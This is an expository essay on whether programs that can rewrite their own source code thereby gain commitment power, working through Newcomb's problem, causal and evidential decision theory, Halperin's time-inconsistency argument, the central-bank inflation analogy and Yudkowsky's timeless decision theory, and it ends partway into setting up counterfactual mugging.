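# Whether Agents That Can Rewrite Their Own Source Code Have Commitment Power

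## Newcomb's problem and what commitment power means

Commitment power is the ability to fix now what one will do later, even if one would otherwise choose differently when the time comes. An enforceable contract gives a person some commitment power, while a New Year's resolution gives very little. Some decision theorists hold that an agent should act as it would earlier have committed itself to act. Some economists reply that this advice presupposes commitment power, which an agent may not have. One answer is that a program able to rewrite its own source code has commitment power, because it can specify its future behaviour in advance.

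Suppose a program that does business for its owner can edit its own code. On Monday it learns that it will be offered a choice between two boxes on Wednesday, and that on Tuesday a predictor will read its code, forecast its choice, and fill one of the boxes based on that forecast. That same Monday, the program edits the part of its code that makes choices. This edit may not settle what it chooses on Wednesday, because the program can still edit that code then.

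Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) point out in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that any agent that is part of its environment and has versatile enough actuators, such as arms and fingers, can in principle change its own source code.

### The choice on Wednesday

The physicist William Newcomb devised Newcomb's problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000, and the other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing, or left it empty if it forecast two-boxing. The agent knows all of this.

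| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. By Wednesday the predictor has finished its work, so nothing the agent does can change what is in the opaque box. Let *q* be the probability that it contains the million. Taking only the opaque box is then worth *q* × $1,000,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever *q* is, so CDT recommends taking both.

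Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act with the highest expected utility, given that the agent performs it. The probability that the million is there differs between the two acts, because the forecast usually matches the choice. If the predictor is right 99 times in 100, one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 plus 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000. EDT therefore recommends one-boxing, and would do so for any predictor with an accuracy above 50.05 per cent.

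One-boxers point out that they end up with the money. Defenders of CDT answer that the predictor has chosen to reward irrational behaviour. This dispute has lasted more than fifty years, but it concerns which choice is rational on Wednesday. If the program can irrevocably resolve on Monday to take one box, CDT recommends doing so, because a resolution made before the predictor reads the code helps cause the predictor to fill the box. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, even claims that all decision theories agree on this, even if the causal agent later sees the full box and wishes it could take both. On Monday, with the 99 per cent predictor, a CDT agent expects about $990,000 if it can bind itself and about $11,000 if it cannot.

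Defenders of CDT can accept this without changing their theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the theory can count it as rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box while still counting one-boxing itself as irrational. The disposition causes the forecast on Tuesday and then the act on Wednesday. This position is coherent, but it doesn't explain what keeps the disposition in place on Wednesday, when an agent reasoning by CDT can gain $1,000 by dropping it.

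### Binding, discretion and time inconsistency

The oldest example of commitment power is Ulysses, who wants to hear the Sirens sing but knows that their song will lure him to his death. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore any orders he gives once the singing starts. Ulysses is binding himself, which means irrevocably using commitment power on a particular future act or plan. Philosophers often use "binding" for the ability as well, and *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) defines it as "the ability to irrevocably commit oneself to some future plan of action". Keeping the two terms separate helps because an agent may have commitment power without ever binding itself.

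Economists call the absence of commitment power discretion. An agent with discretion makes a new choice at each moment, picking whatever is best in the current situation. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, contrasts discretion with rules, which imply commitment. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed why this freedom can be a handicap.

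One of their examples is a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody build there, but if people do, its best option is then to build dams and levees, despite the cost. People can work this out, so unless a law forbids it, they build houses there, and the government then builds the dams. Announcing that there will be no dams changes nothing, because everyone can see that the government will not want to stick to it.

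This is time inconsistency, in which the plan that is best in advance is no longer the best choice when the time comes to carry it out. In Kydland and Prescott's two-period model, what private citizens do in the first period depends partly on what they expect the government to do in the second. The best overall plan takes that influence into account. A government that chooses afresh in the second period ignores it, because the first period is already past. Kydland and Prescott trace the inconsistency to this omission. The two calculations agree only if expectations of later policy don't affect earlier decisions, or if that effect makes no difference to welfare. Inconsistency can arise even when the government is far-sighted and well informed and its goals stay the same.

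Ulysses is different on that last point, because the song changes what he wants. The same is true of the man in Basil Halperin's *Newcomb's problem is just a standard time consistency problem*, who wants his future self to eat half a cookie but eats all of it once it is in front of him. The causal agent's preferences in Newcomb's problem don't change. As Yudkowsky observes, it prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000 on both Monday and Wednesday, and it wants to bind itself only to influence the predictor. So Ulysses' ropes work whether or not the Sirens know about them, whereas binding oneself to one box helps only if the predictor finds out.

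Two more terms concern what the program edits on Monday. A decision procedure is the rule or program that turns an agent's beliefs and goals into acts, for example "work out the causal expected utility of each available act and perform the act with the highest". A policy is a complete assignment of an act to every situation the agent might face. Meacham calls this a comprehensive strategy. It is like a very long table, with rows such as "two boxes, forecast already made: take one" and "contract offered below cost: refuse". Running a procedure on every possible situation would produce a policy, and two different procedures could produce the same one.

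In a rewrite, a program replaces part or all of its decision procedure or goals. The agent that runs afterwards is its successor. Stokey describes a government with commitment power as tying the hands of its successors, meaning later governments. The phrase applies almost literally to a program, except that the program also writes the successor it is trying to bind.

### Intending, replacing a procedure, removing an option

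People who discuss commitment tend to confuse three things an agent can do in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) has a clear example of each.

An agent can form an intention. In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, a billionaire offers you a million dollars if at midnight tonight you intend to drink, tomorrow afternoon, a toxin that will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You need not drink it to get the money, which will be in your account hours before the time to drink. Kavka's rules exclude hypnotists and side bets, so you have only a bare intention to rely on. But you know tonight that you will have no reason to drink tomorrow afternoon, and it is hard to intend what you are confident you will not do. The philosophers David Gauthier and Edward McClennen think that a rational agent would drink, because it sticks to plans that it did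 well to adopt. Many others find this absurd. For the program, the counterpart of an intention is a note to itself, "take one box on Wednesday". The program will read the note on Wednesday, but if its unchanged decision procedure is CDT, it will disregard it.

An agent can also replace its decision procedure. Derek Parfit imagines a robber who threatens to shoot a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man expects the robber to kill them all anyway, so he takes a drug that makes him irrational for a short while and tells the robber to go ahead. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber's only sensible course is to leave before the police come. The drug temporarily changes how the man reasons about his options, but he could still open the safe. Similarly, a program could overwrite the module that computes causal expected utility with one that takes a single box.

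Finally, an agent can remove the later option, as Ulysses does. Once the singing starts, he reasons as badly as he feared, but he cannot move to act on it. The program might get the same result by having its owner disconnect it from the transparent box before Tuesday. A milder version penalizes the option instead of removing it, as retirement accounts do by charging for early withdrawals.

Meacham considers two things one might mean by an agent that can bind itself. The agent might have extra willpower, so that it always carries out its plans. Or it might have extra options, so that at each point it can pick a whole policy and skip straight to the outcome that following the policy would have produced, without making any more choices. (He also allows for partial versions, which fix some later choices and leave the rest open.) Willpower doesn't help an agent that always does what its decision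 theory recommends. If its plan agrees with the theory at every step, it would have done the same without willpower. If the plan departs from the theory at some step, an agent that carries it out has stopped following the theory. An option to skip ahead does help, because the theory can recommend taking that option on Monday, and the agent then has no choice left on Wednesday at which it could disobey the theory.

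Much of the writing on the subject is looser than this. Halperin tells the agent, if there is still time, to tie its hands, modify its brain, edit its DNA or impose a moral code on itself, as though these were equivalent. *Pre-Commitment*, Chris_Leong's entry in the Alignment Forum's wiki, lists talking about one's plans in public, handing over a deposit and rewriting one's source code all as examples of "formal" pre-commitment. Yudkowsky's irrevocable resolution is nominally an intention, but he supposes a mental capacity that carries resolutions through with no chance to reconsider, so forming one in effect removes the option.

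Rewriting source code seems to replace the agent's decision procedure. The successor still has a choice to make on Wednesday. Whether the rewrite also removes an option, as the ropes do, depends on facts about the successor and its surroundings, which can't be inferred just from the agent's ability to modify its own code.

### Three positions

Halperin holds that commitment power is an extra assumption. An agent that has it before the forecast should commit to taking one box, while an agent already standing in front of the boxes should take both. Standard theory gives either answer, depending on which moment is meant. A commenter on Halperin's post replies that the assumption is true of agents that can modify their own source code. Yudkowsky and others think that a good decision procedure doesn't need commitment power, because it would take one box even without preparing in advance. One such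 procedure is updateless decision theory (UDT), which follows the policy that was best according to the agent's prior beliefs, regardless of what the agent has learned since. "Logical" decision theories are also of this kind. According to the wiki page *Newcomb's Problem*, they have an agent decide as though it were choosing the output of its own algorithm.

These positions differ on three questions. The first is whether the program can undo on Wednesday the edit it made on Monday. If it can, and its successor has any reason to, the edit may have been no more than an intention. The second is whether the rewrite came early enough. The causal argument for binding oneself works only if the rewrite comes before the forecast, and a Monday rewrite cannot affect a forecast based on a copy of the code taken on Sunday. The third is whether the predictor can see the rewrite and trust it. If it cannot,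 it will forecast two-boxing and leave the opaque box empty, and a program that has bound itself to taking one box will get nothing, $1,000 less than if it had left its code alone.

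## The view that commitment power is an extra assumption

Halperin works on monetary economics, where a model has to specify who moves when and which players can bind themselves. He thinks people usually describe Newcomb's problem without specifying either. Once they specify both, he argues, textbook expected utility theory gives a clear answer for each moment. If he is right, Newcomb's problem reveals no deep flaw in standard decision theory, and nobody needs a new theory to deal with it. He rates his confidence in this as "medium".

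### One game at two moments

Halperin puts $100 in the transparent box instead of the usual $1,000, which doesn't affect the reasoning. In his static version of the game, the agent chooses after the predictor has moved. Taking both boxes is then $100 better, whether or not the million is there, because the choice can't change what is in the closed box.

Halperin also asks the reader to imagine that this choice happens only once and has no effect on anything later. In ordinary life, other people learn from what we do, so giving up $100 to be known as a one-boxer could be sensible. He suspects that such intuitions influence how people judge the thought experiment. Without a reputation to protect or a second round, he says, a one-boxer gives up money for nothing.

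The dynamic version adds a move before the predictor acts, in which the agent can either bind itself to taking only one box or do nothing. Economists solve such a game backwards, from the last choice to the first. If the agent does nothing, it will end up in the static game and take both boxes. The predictor foresees this and leaves the opaque box empty, so the agent gets $100. If the agent binds itself, the predictor foresees that too and the agent gets $1,000,000, so it chooses to bind itself.

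The option of tying one's hands is a branch that the modeller has put in the game tree. If we delete it, the agent may still wish on Monday that it could bind itself, but it will get $100. This is why Halperin treats commitment power as an extra assumption. An agent can be perfectly rational and face a perfect predictor and still not have it. (He makes the same complaint about "program equilibrium", a concept from game theory in which players submit programs that they cannot afterwards change.)

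Other economists have given similar advice about preparing. In *Solving Newcomb's problem with (possibly non) expected utility theory*, John Q (2016) first asks how likely it is that such a predictor exists. If the chance is as high as 1 in 10, he would cultivate a disposition to take one box. At a 1 in 10 chance, that disposition is worth $100,000 in expectation if the predictor makes no mistakes.

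The claim that expected utility theory gives both answers has a problem, though. The static answer comes from CDT, which is only one way of calculating expected utility. An agent that follows EDT and faces a 99 per cent predictor will prefer one box on both Monday and Wednesday, so it has no time inconsistency here for commitment power to fix. A commenter on the post similarly objects that Newcomb's problem may reveal a flaw in how CDT models causes, which other theories that maximize expected utility need not share.

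Halperin writes that he cannot figure out what "causal" and "evidential" mean in the contexts he cares about, and asks whether we should treat the predictor as another player instead of as an uncertain state of the world. But treating the predictor as a player assumes the causal answer, because game theory normally holds the other players' moves fixed when it compares a player's options. His argument is therefore best read as a claim about agents that reason causally, and for them it seems correct.

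*A robust resolution of Newcomb's paradox* (Weber 2016) models the predictor as a player that wants only to be right. The predictor fills the opaque box or leaves it empty, and the agent then chooses without seeing what is inside. The agent thinks there is some probability *p* that the predictor can still observe this choice and change the contents to match. A risk-neutral agent that gives up the transparent box loses $1,000 for certain and gains *p* × $1,000,000 in expectation, so it should take one box whenever *p* is at least 1 in 1,000. If *p* is 1 per cent, for example, the agent gives up $1,000 for an expected gain of $10,000.

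Weber's agent has no commitment power and reasons only about effects, yet it may take one box in the moment because the predictor cannot commit to what it put in the box. This supports Halperin's view that the order of moves matters a great deal, but it also makes his static answer depend on near-certainty that the predictor has finished. Two-boxers can fairly reply that the usual problem stipulates that the predictor has finished, and that Weber's agent also takes both boxes when *p* is zero.

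### What Soares's exposition assumes

Halperin thinks much of the confusion comes from writers who switch between the two moments without noticing. His main example is Nate Soares's *An introduction to Newcomblike problems*. Soares is interested in decision theory because he wants to know which decision algorithms would perform well in an artificial intelligence.

Soares draws Newcomb's problem as a causal graph with four nodes. "You (yesterday)" is the algorithm the agent was running the day before. The predictor observes it and decides whether to fill the box. "You (today)" is the algorithm now choosing between the boxes, and the fourth node is the money, which depends on the predictor and on "You (today)". Soares says of yesterday's algorithm that "we assume that its value determines the contents of *You (today)*".

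According to Halperin, that sentence introduces commitment power. If yesterday's algorithm determines today's, then an agent that had a one-boxing algorithm yesterday will take one box today, even if it would gain by taking both. Tying one's hands has the same effect in the dynamic game, but there the agent may or may not have that option, whereas Soares assumes it in his graph.

The assumption matters to Soares's argument. CDT compares the two acts by changing "You (today)" and leaving everything else alone, including the probability that the box is full. Soares says this is where CDT goes wrong, because the predictor's decision and today's choice depend on the same algorithm. If today's algorithm could differ freely from yesterday's, there would be no such connection for CDT to ignore.

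However, an algorithm can stay the same overnight without anyone having used commitment power. A thermostat follows the same rule today as yesterday without having committed itself to anything. Soares's graph includes only this continuity, and doesn't give the agent any ability to settle its later behaviour. Every version of Newcomb's problem needs continuity in some form, because otherwise a prediction made in advance could not be reliable. Halperin's own static game includes a machine that scans the agent's brain beforehand and predicts its choice with very high accuracy. Continuity is also compatible with discretion, since a CDT agent that chooses afresh at every moment is easy to predict: it will take both boxes every time.

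The charge is stronger against a different passage. Soares suggests that you can see the appeal of one-boxing by noticing that you would like to precommit *now*, and then doing so by becoming the type of person who takes one box. If "now" is before the prediction, this is Halperin's dynamic game, and a causal agent will agree. If the boxes are already on the table, it is too late for becoming that type of person to affect what is in them. Soares doesn't say which he means. He also offers an argument for one-boxing that requires no commitment. If the predictor works by simulating people, an agent facing the boxes can't tell whether it is the real one or the simulation.

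Halperin also applies his diagnosis to Parfit's hitchhiker. A traveller is dying in the desert, and a driver who is good at predicting people will rescue him only if the driver expects him to pay once they reach town. In the desert the traveller wants to be someone who will pay, but in town he would rather keep his money. Halperin calls this obviously a case of dynamic inconsistency, because the two relevant acts take place at different times. He is less sure about a prisoner's dilemma played against one's own clone. Before the cloning, a player would like to commit to cooperating, but afterwards the player would like to defect.

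### The central bank's version

Halperin's best argument that no new theory is needed is that economists have already dealt with the same problem elsewhere. Suppose a central bank chooses the rate of inflation, π, after the public has formed an expectation of it, πᵉ, and used that expectation to set wages and prices. Inflation is costly, but inflation that is higher than people expected raises employment for a while. The economists Robert Barro and David Gordon used a simple formula for the bank's loss:

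(a/2)π² − b(π − πᵉ)

The first term is the cost of inflation, which rises with its square. The second is the benefit of inflation being higher than people expect. The weights on the two are *a* and *b*, and the bank wants to minimise the loss. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, the loss is ½π² − 2(π − πᵉ). The table shows the loss when inflation and expected inflation are each 0 or 2 per cent, next to the standard payoffs in Newcomb's problem.

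| Public expects | Bank chooses | Loss | Rank | Counterpart in Newcomb's problem | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 − 4 = −2 | Best | Forecast one box, take both | $1,001,000 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 | Second | Forecast one box, take one | $1,000,000 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 − 0 = 2 | Third | Forecast both boxes, take both | $1,000 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 + 4 = 4 | Worst | Forecast both boxes, take one | $0 |

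The bank ranks its outcomes in the same order as the player in Newcomb's problem. Inflating cuts the bank's loss by 2 whatever the public expects, just as taking the second box adds $1,000 whatever the predictor forecast. The bank's loss is also lower by 4 if the public expects no inflation, whatever the bank then does, just as the player gets $1 million more if the predictor forecast that the player would take only one box, whatever the player then does.

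A bank with discretion takes πᵉ as given and picks the π that minimizes its loss, which is always *b*/*a*, or 2 per cent. The public knows this. As Barro and Gordon argue in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural Rate Model* (1983, reprinted in 2019), people would be unreasonable to keep expectations that they know the policymaker has reason to defeat. So people expect 2 per cent inflation and get it, and the bank's loss is 2 with no gain in employment. If the bank could bind itself before people formed their expectations, actual and expected inflation would be equal and the surprise term would disappear. The loss would then be ½π², which is lowest at zero inflation.

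In Barro and Gordon's model, the policymaker and the public both act rationally and want the same thing, but inflation is still too high. Halperin thinks that the causal agent who leaves with $1,000 likewise reasoned well but lacked commitment power.

Kydland and Prescott described the general problem behind this argument in 1977, and its best-known application is to central banks. As far as Halperin knows, *Rational expectations of government policy* (Frydman, O'Driscoll and Schotter, 1982) was the first paper to identify it with Newcomb's problem. According to Weber, their point is that people who anticipate a government's measures may act in ways that undo them, so a government that cannot commit to its future actions does worse than one that can.

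Broome (1989), in *An economic Newcomb problem*, calls the theory of rational expectations "a perfect example of a practical Newcomb problem". His government decides whether to expand the money supply. In Weber's summary, the best outcome is an unexpected expansion, which raises employment. The second best is no expansion when people expect none, which changes nothing. The third is an expected expansion, which only causes inflation, and the worst is no expansion when people expect one, which causes a recession. If people's expectations are rational, the government ends up with the third outcome, inflation.

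The comparison also makes Newcomb's problem look less mysterious, because it doesn't need an effect that comes before its cause. According to an Econlib post prompted by a comment of Yudkowsky's, monetary policy has "long and variable leads", because people can partly forecast changes in the money supply, so prices and output mostly respond before the changes happen.

### How far the parallel goes

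Halperin calls the two problems "completely equivalent" because they rank the four outcomes identically. That ranking shows that inflating, like two-boxing, is better whatever the forecast, but when forecasts can be wrong, the value of committing also depends on the sizes of the payoffs. In Newcomb's problem, the gain from taking the second box is a thousandth of the prize, so committing to one box is better if the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time. In the example above, the gain from inflating is half the gain from a forecast of zero inflation (2 against 4). If the public's forecast is right with probability *q*, a bank that commits to zero inflation has an expected loss of 4(1 − *q*), and one that commits to 2 per cent has an expected loss of 4*q* − 2. Zero inflation is better only if *q* is above 75 per cent.

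A more serious difference is how the forecasts are made. The Minneapolis Fed describes rational expectations as the assumption that people tend to consider all available information relevant to the consequences of their decisions, and tend not to repeat past mistakes. This information can include what the government has already done, but it need not include the central bank's decision procedure, whereas a predictor that reads code sees the procedure itself.

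Two central banks might share the loss function above but set inflation differently. One minimizes its loss afresh each time, and the other follows a procedure that always sets inflation to zero. A predictor that reads their procedures will expect 2 per cent from the first bank and zero from the second. A public that knows only their incentives will expect 2 per cent from both, and the second bank will get the worst outcome in the table until its record changes people's minds. So the economic model is good evidence about agents whose forecasters see only their incentives, but weaker evidence about agents whose forecasters can see how they make decisions, which is the case that interests one-boxers.

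Central banks also set policy repeatedly, while Halperin specifies that Newcomb's problem happens only once. Repetition lets a bank build a reputation, but it makes the theory's predictions less definite. Ireland (1998), in *Expectations, Credibility, and Time-Consistent Monetary Policy*, discusses a model with several equilibria, meaning several combinations of policy and expectations that are consistent with each other. He suggests that this comes from assuming rational expectations, and proposes other restrictions on expectations under which the bank can build credibility. This ambiguity doesn't arise with a predictor that reads code, because the code determines the forecast.

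### Whether a theory could avoid time inconsistency

Halperin's most charitable description of the search for new decision theories is that it is a search for one "which is immune to time consistency problems". He thinks this is futile if the theory is supposed to work for any preferences in any environment. He acknowledges that he has no impossibility proof and argues by analogy. Many games have more than one equilibrium. Economists can guarantee a single one by restricting the players' preferences or the environment, but nobody expects a decision theory to guarantee it in every game. He would prefer to change the incentives agents face.

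Halperin's pessimism seems justified when preferences change, as they do for the man with the cookie, because any theory that tells people to act on their current preferences will tell him to eat all of it. But his claim also covers cases where preferences stay the same, such as Newcomb's problem, and there it is less obvious that a theory must give conflicting advice.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, studies agents who have stable preferences, update their beliefs in the standard way, and know that they will choose rationally at every step. He finds that under an attractive form of CDT, such an agent can rationally settle on a plan that it can't rationally carry out, in a variant of Newcomb's problem with more than one stage. Stable preferences therefore don't protect every theory from time inconsistency. This helps Halperin, but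 it doesn't show that every theory must fail. A theory that always tells the agent to follow the plan that was best by its original beliefs and goals would never tell it to abandon that plan, though Halperin could reply that this just assumes commitment power under another name.

Economists themselves have an idea very close to what UDT recommends. Suppose a central bank becomes able to bind itself today, when the public already expects zero inflation. Its best plan is to inflate by 2 per cent today, while the surprise still works, and bind itself to zero from tomorrow. But if it drew up a new plan tomorrow, it would want one last surprise then too. Under the economist Michael Woodford's "timeless perspective", the bank avoids this by following the rule it would have chosen long before. Halperin agrees with Woodford, but describes this as a way of looking at policy problems and not as an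 alternative decision theory. He doesn't explain why UDT should count as something different.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers a sympathetic reading similar to Halperin's charitable one. It proposes leaving the question of which choices are rational to decision theory, and creating a separate "commitment theory" about what agents should bind themselves to do. In one example, a blackmailer who predicts people well threatens to reveal a secret unless the victim pays $100. Making the threat costs him a little, so he makes it only if he predicts that the victim will pay. According to the post, everyone agrees that a person who can commit beforehand to refusing should do so.

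The author then recommends making a single general commitment, as early as possible, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to doing. Unlike Halperin, who thinks agents may lack commitment power, the author thinks people have it to some degree, because brains are physical systems and thinking changes them. For example, someone who resolves at night to get up early may do it in the morning despite not feeling like it. The author concedes that whether a person could keep such a commitment with their life at stake is an empirical question.

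## The view that self-modifying agents have commitment power

Halperin objects in *Newcomb's problem is just a standard time consistency problem* that program equilibrium assumes commitment power. Halperin argues that if a player could rewrite its program after the other player had read it, that player would have discretion again. A commenter on the post replies that an agent able to rewrite its own code does have commitment power, so nobody needs to assume it separately.

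Halperin thinks that a chance to rewrite takes commitment power away, while the commenter thinks that the ability to rewrite supplies it. They seem to be picturing rewrites at different times. Halperin's player rewrites its program after the other player has read it, but the commenter's agent would have to rewrite itself beforehand. The comment is only a few sentences long and doesn't explain why such a rewrite would be a commitment, but the reasoning is easy to reconstruct.

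### From editing code to settling a choice

Take again the program that does business for its owner and learns on Monday about Wednesday's boxes.

1. Whatever the program does on Wednesday will be the output of the code it runs on Wednesday.
2. The program can change that code on Monday.
3. The predictor reads the code on Tuesday and fills the opaque box if it forecasts that the code will output "one box".
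4. So by changing its code on Monday, the program can settle what it will do on Wednesday and also cause the predictor to fill the box.
5. If the program cares only about money, CDT therefore recommends the change.

Programs seem to differ from people at step 1. Someone who resolves to get up early will still be tired in the morning and may give in to the tiredness. A program that has written its resolution into the code that makes the choice has no separate will that could overrule that code. If this is right, the game includes the option to commit whenever the player can edit itself in time, even if the modeller doesn't draw that branch.

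In step 3, the agent benefits only from a change in what the program will actually do. Yudkowsky makes this explicit about his own predictor with a story about a rabbi who avoided a red light by driving through a petrol station. The rabbi held that this was permissible as long as he intended to buy petrol when he turned in and changed his mind afterwards. Such a manoeuvre wouldn't fool the predictor, which responds to the choice the agent ends up making. An edit that changed only the program's stated plans would therefore gain the agent nothing.

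The steps rely only on ordinary causation, since the agent edits its code before the predictor reads it, and the predictor reads it before filling the box. A reader can follow them without accepting EDT or a new decision theory. The argument therefore works as a reply to Halperin, who already agrees that an agent able to bind itself before the forecast should do so.

### What a rewrite is worth

With the 99 per cent predictor, the program can expect $990,000 if it rewrites itself to take one box, and $11,000 if it leaves its code alone and takes both. CDT can use these figures on Monday because what the program does still affects the forecast. The program would pay up to the difference, $979,000, for the rewrite.

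One can reach the same figure another way. The rewrite raises the chance that the box is full from 1 to 99 per cent, which is worth $980,000, and costs the program the $1,000 that its successor will leave behind on Wednesday. If the predictor is right with probability *p*, the rewrite is worth a net $2,000,000*p* − $1,001,000.

| Predictor's accuracy | Expected payoff with the rewrite | Expected payoff without it | Most the program would pay |
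|---|---|---|---|
| 50.05% | $500,500 | $500,500 | $0 |
| 60% | $600,000 | $401,000 | $199,000 |
| 90% | $900,000 | $101,000 | $799,000 |
| 99% | $990,000 | $11,000 | $979,000 |
| 100% | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $999,000 |

The rewrite can be worthwhile even if the program is unlikely to be offered the boxes. With a 99 per cent predictor and a 1 in 1,000 chance of facing the problem, the expected gain from the rewrite is $979, which is probably more than it costs to edit a few lines of code.

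Agents that can't edit themselves often have to give something up to get a means of commitment from outside. Yudkowsky discusses a game of McClennen's in which Row moves first and Column moves second. In the version below, Row decides whether to trust Column, and Column decides whether to cooperate or exploit Row. Row's payoff is listed first in each pair.

| | Column cooperates | Column exploits |
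|---|---|---|
| Row trusts | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Row does not trust | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Exploiting is better for Column whatever Row does. Row can see this and doesn't trust Column, so each gets 2. If Column could bind itself to cooperate, and Row knew it had, Column would get 3. McClennen points out that devices for binding oneself typically reduce the payoff. If the device takes away 0.2, Column ends up with 2.8, which is still better than 2. A program in Column's position might keep nearly all of the 3 by editing itself instead. Yudkowsky adds that Column would be wiser to bind itself to cooperate only if Row trusts it, which protects Column from the payoff of 1. Such a condition is easy to write in code.

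### Storing a plan and carrying it out later

The rewrite needs very little machinery. Let `cdt` be the program's existing decision procedure. The program wraps it in another procedure, which has a memory for plans and one conditional statement:

```
plans = {}

choose(situation):
    if situation is in plans:
        return plans[situation]
    otherwise:
        return cdt(situation)
```

On Monday the memory is empty, so the wrapper passes the news about the boxes to `cdt`. One available act is to store the plan "boxes on Wednesday: take one". CDT values storing it at $990,000 and not storing it at $11,000, so the program stores it. On Wednesday the wrapper finds the plan and takes one box without calling `cdt`, which would have taken both.

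A mere note to itself would not have this effect, because CDT would read the note and disregard it. The wrapper consults the stored plan before CDT has a chance to run. (Whether the program could delete the plan on Tuesday night is another matter.)

Schwarz accepts the objection that the agent isn't really choosing one box on Wednesday, but he doesn't regard it as a problem. He grants for the sake of argument that ideally rational agents would bind themselves to one box if they knew about the set-up before the prediction. He says that when the time came, they would decide nothing and would "blindly execute the plan to which they have bound themselves". On his view, an agent can't rationally decide to take one box, though a rational agent might end up taking one. A defender of CDT can therefore welcome the wrapper without giving up any part of the theory.

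The wrapper handles only situations that the program has already planned for. If the boxes appear on Wednesday with a different description or slightly different sums, the lookup may fail, and the program will then follow CDT and take both. A longer list of plans would help a little, but a general rule would help much more, and Yudkowsky argues that agents able to modify themselves would adopt one.

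### Yudkowsky's claim about self-modifying agents

*Timeless Decision Theory* proposes that an agent treat its decision as the output of an abstract computation. A predictor that models the agent well is in effect running the same computation, so a timeless agent accounts for the predictor's response when it chooses, and takes one box in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky claims that a causal or evidential agent that can modify itself would choose to imitate a timeless agent "on a large class of problems".

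Yudkowsky's causal agent expects to face Newcomb's problem soon, and it compares keeping its algorithm with switching to one that is the same except that it takes only the opaque box. With a reliable predictor, switching causes a payoff of $1,000,000 and keeping the old algorithm causes a payoff of $1,000. Yudkowsky calls an algorithm reflectively inconsistent if an agent using it wishes it had a different one, and he hopes defenders of CDT will concede that CDT is reflectively inconsistent here.

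The philosopher James Joyce comes close to conceding this view. In a passage Yudkowsky quotes, Joyce imagines Rachel, who follows causal decision theory (CDT) and faces Newcomb's problem. She admits that she would have been better off as the type of person who refuses the $1,000. She still thinks she should take it, whatever type she is, because wishing to be the other type is only wishing for better options. Her answer is reasonable once the boxes are in front of her. But a program that can rewrite itself before the prediction is made can become the other type, and CDT tells it to do so.

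Yudkowsky himself points out that this doesn't show that CDT is irrational, using an example he calls the Alphabetical Box. A superintelligence that can monitor thoughts offers an agent box A, with $1,000, or box B, with $2,000, and will kill the agent's small daughter unless the agent picks box A solely because A comes first in the alphabet. Taking box A to save her doesn't count, because the agent would still be weighing consequences. A human parent might be unable to comply, but an artificial agent that can edit its own code could add an exception that makes it choose alphabetically, without calculating anything, for one hour on one date. Almost any agent would want to make this change, but that hardly shows that choosing alphabetically is rational.

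Yudkowsky therefore restricts the claim to "decision-determined" problems, in which an agent's payoff depends on what it chooses, or would choose, and not on how it reaches the choice. Newcomb's problem usually qualifies, but Nozick's original version doesn't, because his predictor also leaves the box empty if it forecasts that the agent will decide by flipping a coin. An agent can still have an excellent reason to rewrite itself in a problem outside this class, as it does in the Alphabetical Box, but there it has no such reason to imitate a timeless agent.

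The claim also requires the agent to anticipate the problem, since a causal agent that first considers Newcomb's problem while looking at the boxes will take both. The agent must also understand how the problem works and care about outcomes, not about which algorithm it runs. An agent that valued its causal reasoning enough would turn down any sum to keep it. Yudkowsky calls such an agent reflectively consistent, but only trivially. He also admits that he has never seen a formal framework for comparing the expected utility of whole decision algorithms, so the argument has to proceed problem by problem.

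He describes two agents to show how a causal agent might do more than patch one problem at a time. Gloria works out what each type of choice would earn in a decision-determined problem and makes the choice with the best result. Reena is a causal agent who always keeps her resolutions. If Reena learns that she will face a decision-determined problem, but not which one, she can't resolve on a specific act, so she resolves to do whatever Gloria would do. If she might face such a problem without warning, she makes the same resolution about all of them. She and Gloria already agree on problems where only her actual acts matter, so this broader resolution turns her into Gloria.

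Reena's own reasoning doesn't fully support this last step, because a causal agent gains nothing by resolving to take one box when the predictor made its prediction before she resolved to do so. The step seems sound for later predictors, and it means the wrapper no longer needs a complete list.

Evidential agents already take one box, so the claim about them needs a different example. Yudkowsky uses one he calls Newcomb's Soda. Subjects in a trial drink one of two sodas, assigned at random with equal chances. One soda gives them an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, the other for vanilla. Those who drank the chocolate soda later receive $1,000,000, and anyone who eats vanilla ice cream receives $1,000. In past trials, 90 per cent of the people who ate each flavour had drunk the matching soda.

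When choosing an ice cream, an evidential agent values chocolate at 0.9 × $1,000,000, or $900,000, and vanilla at 0.1 × $1,000,000 plus $1,000, or $101,000, so it eats chocolate. Before anyone hands out the sodas, though, committing to a flavour gives the agent no evidence about which soda it will get. Vanilla is then worth $501,000 and chocolate $500,000, so the agent would pay up to $1,000 to rewrite itself as a vanilla eater. An agent that follows EDT can therefore still want commitment power.

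### Rewriting oneself the day before a coin toss

In a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after tails. The agent knows these rules. The coin has landed tails, and the predictor is asking for the money.

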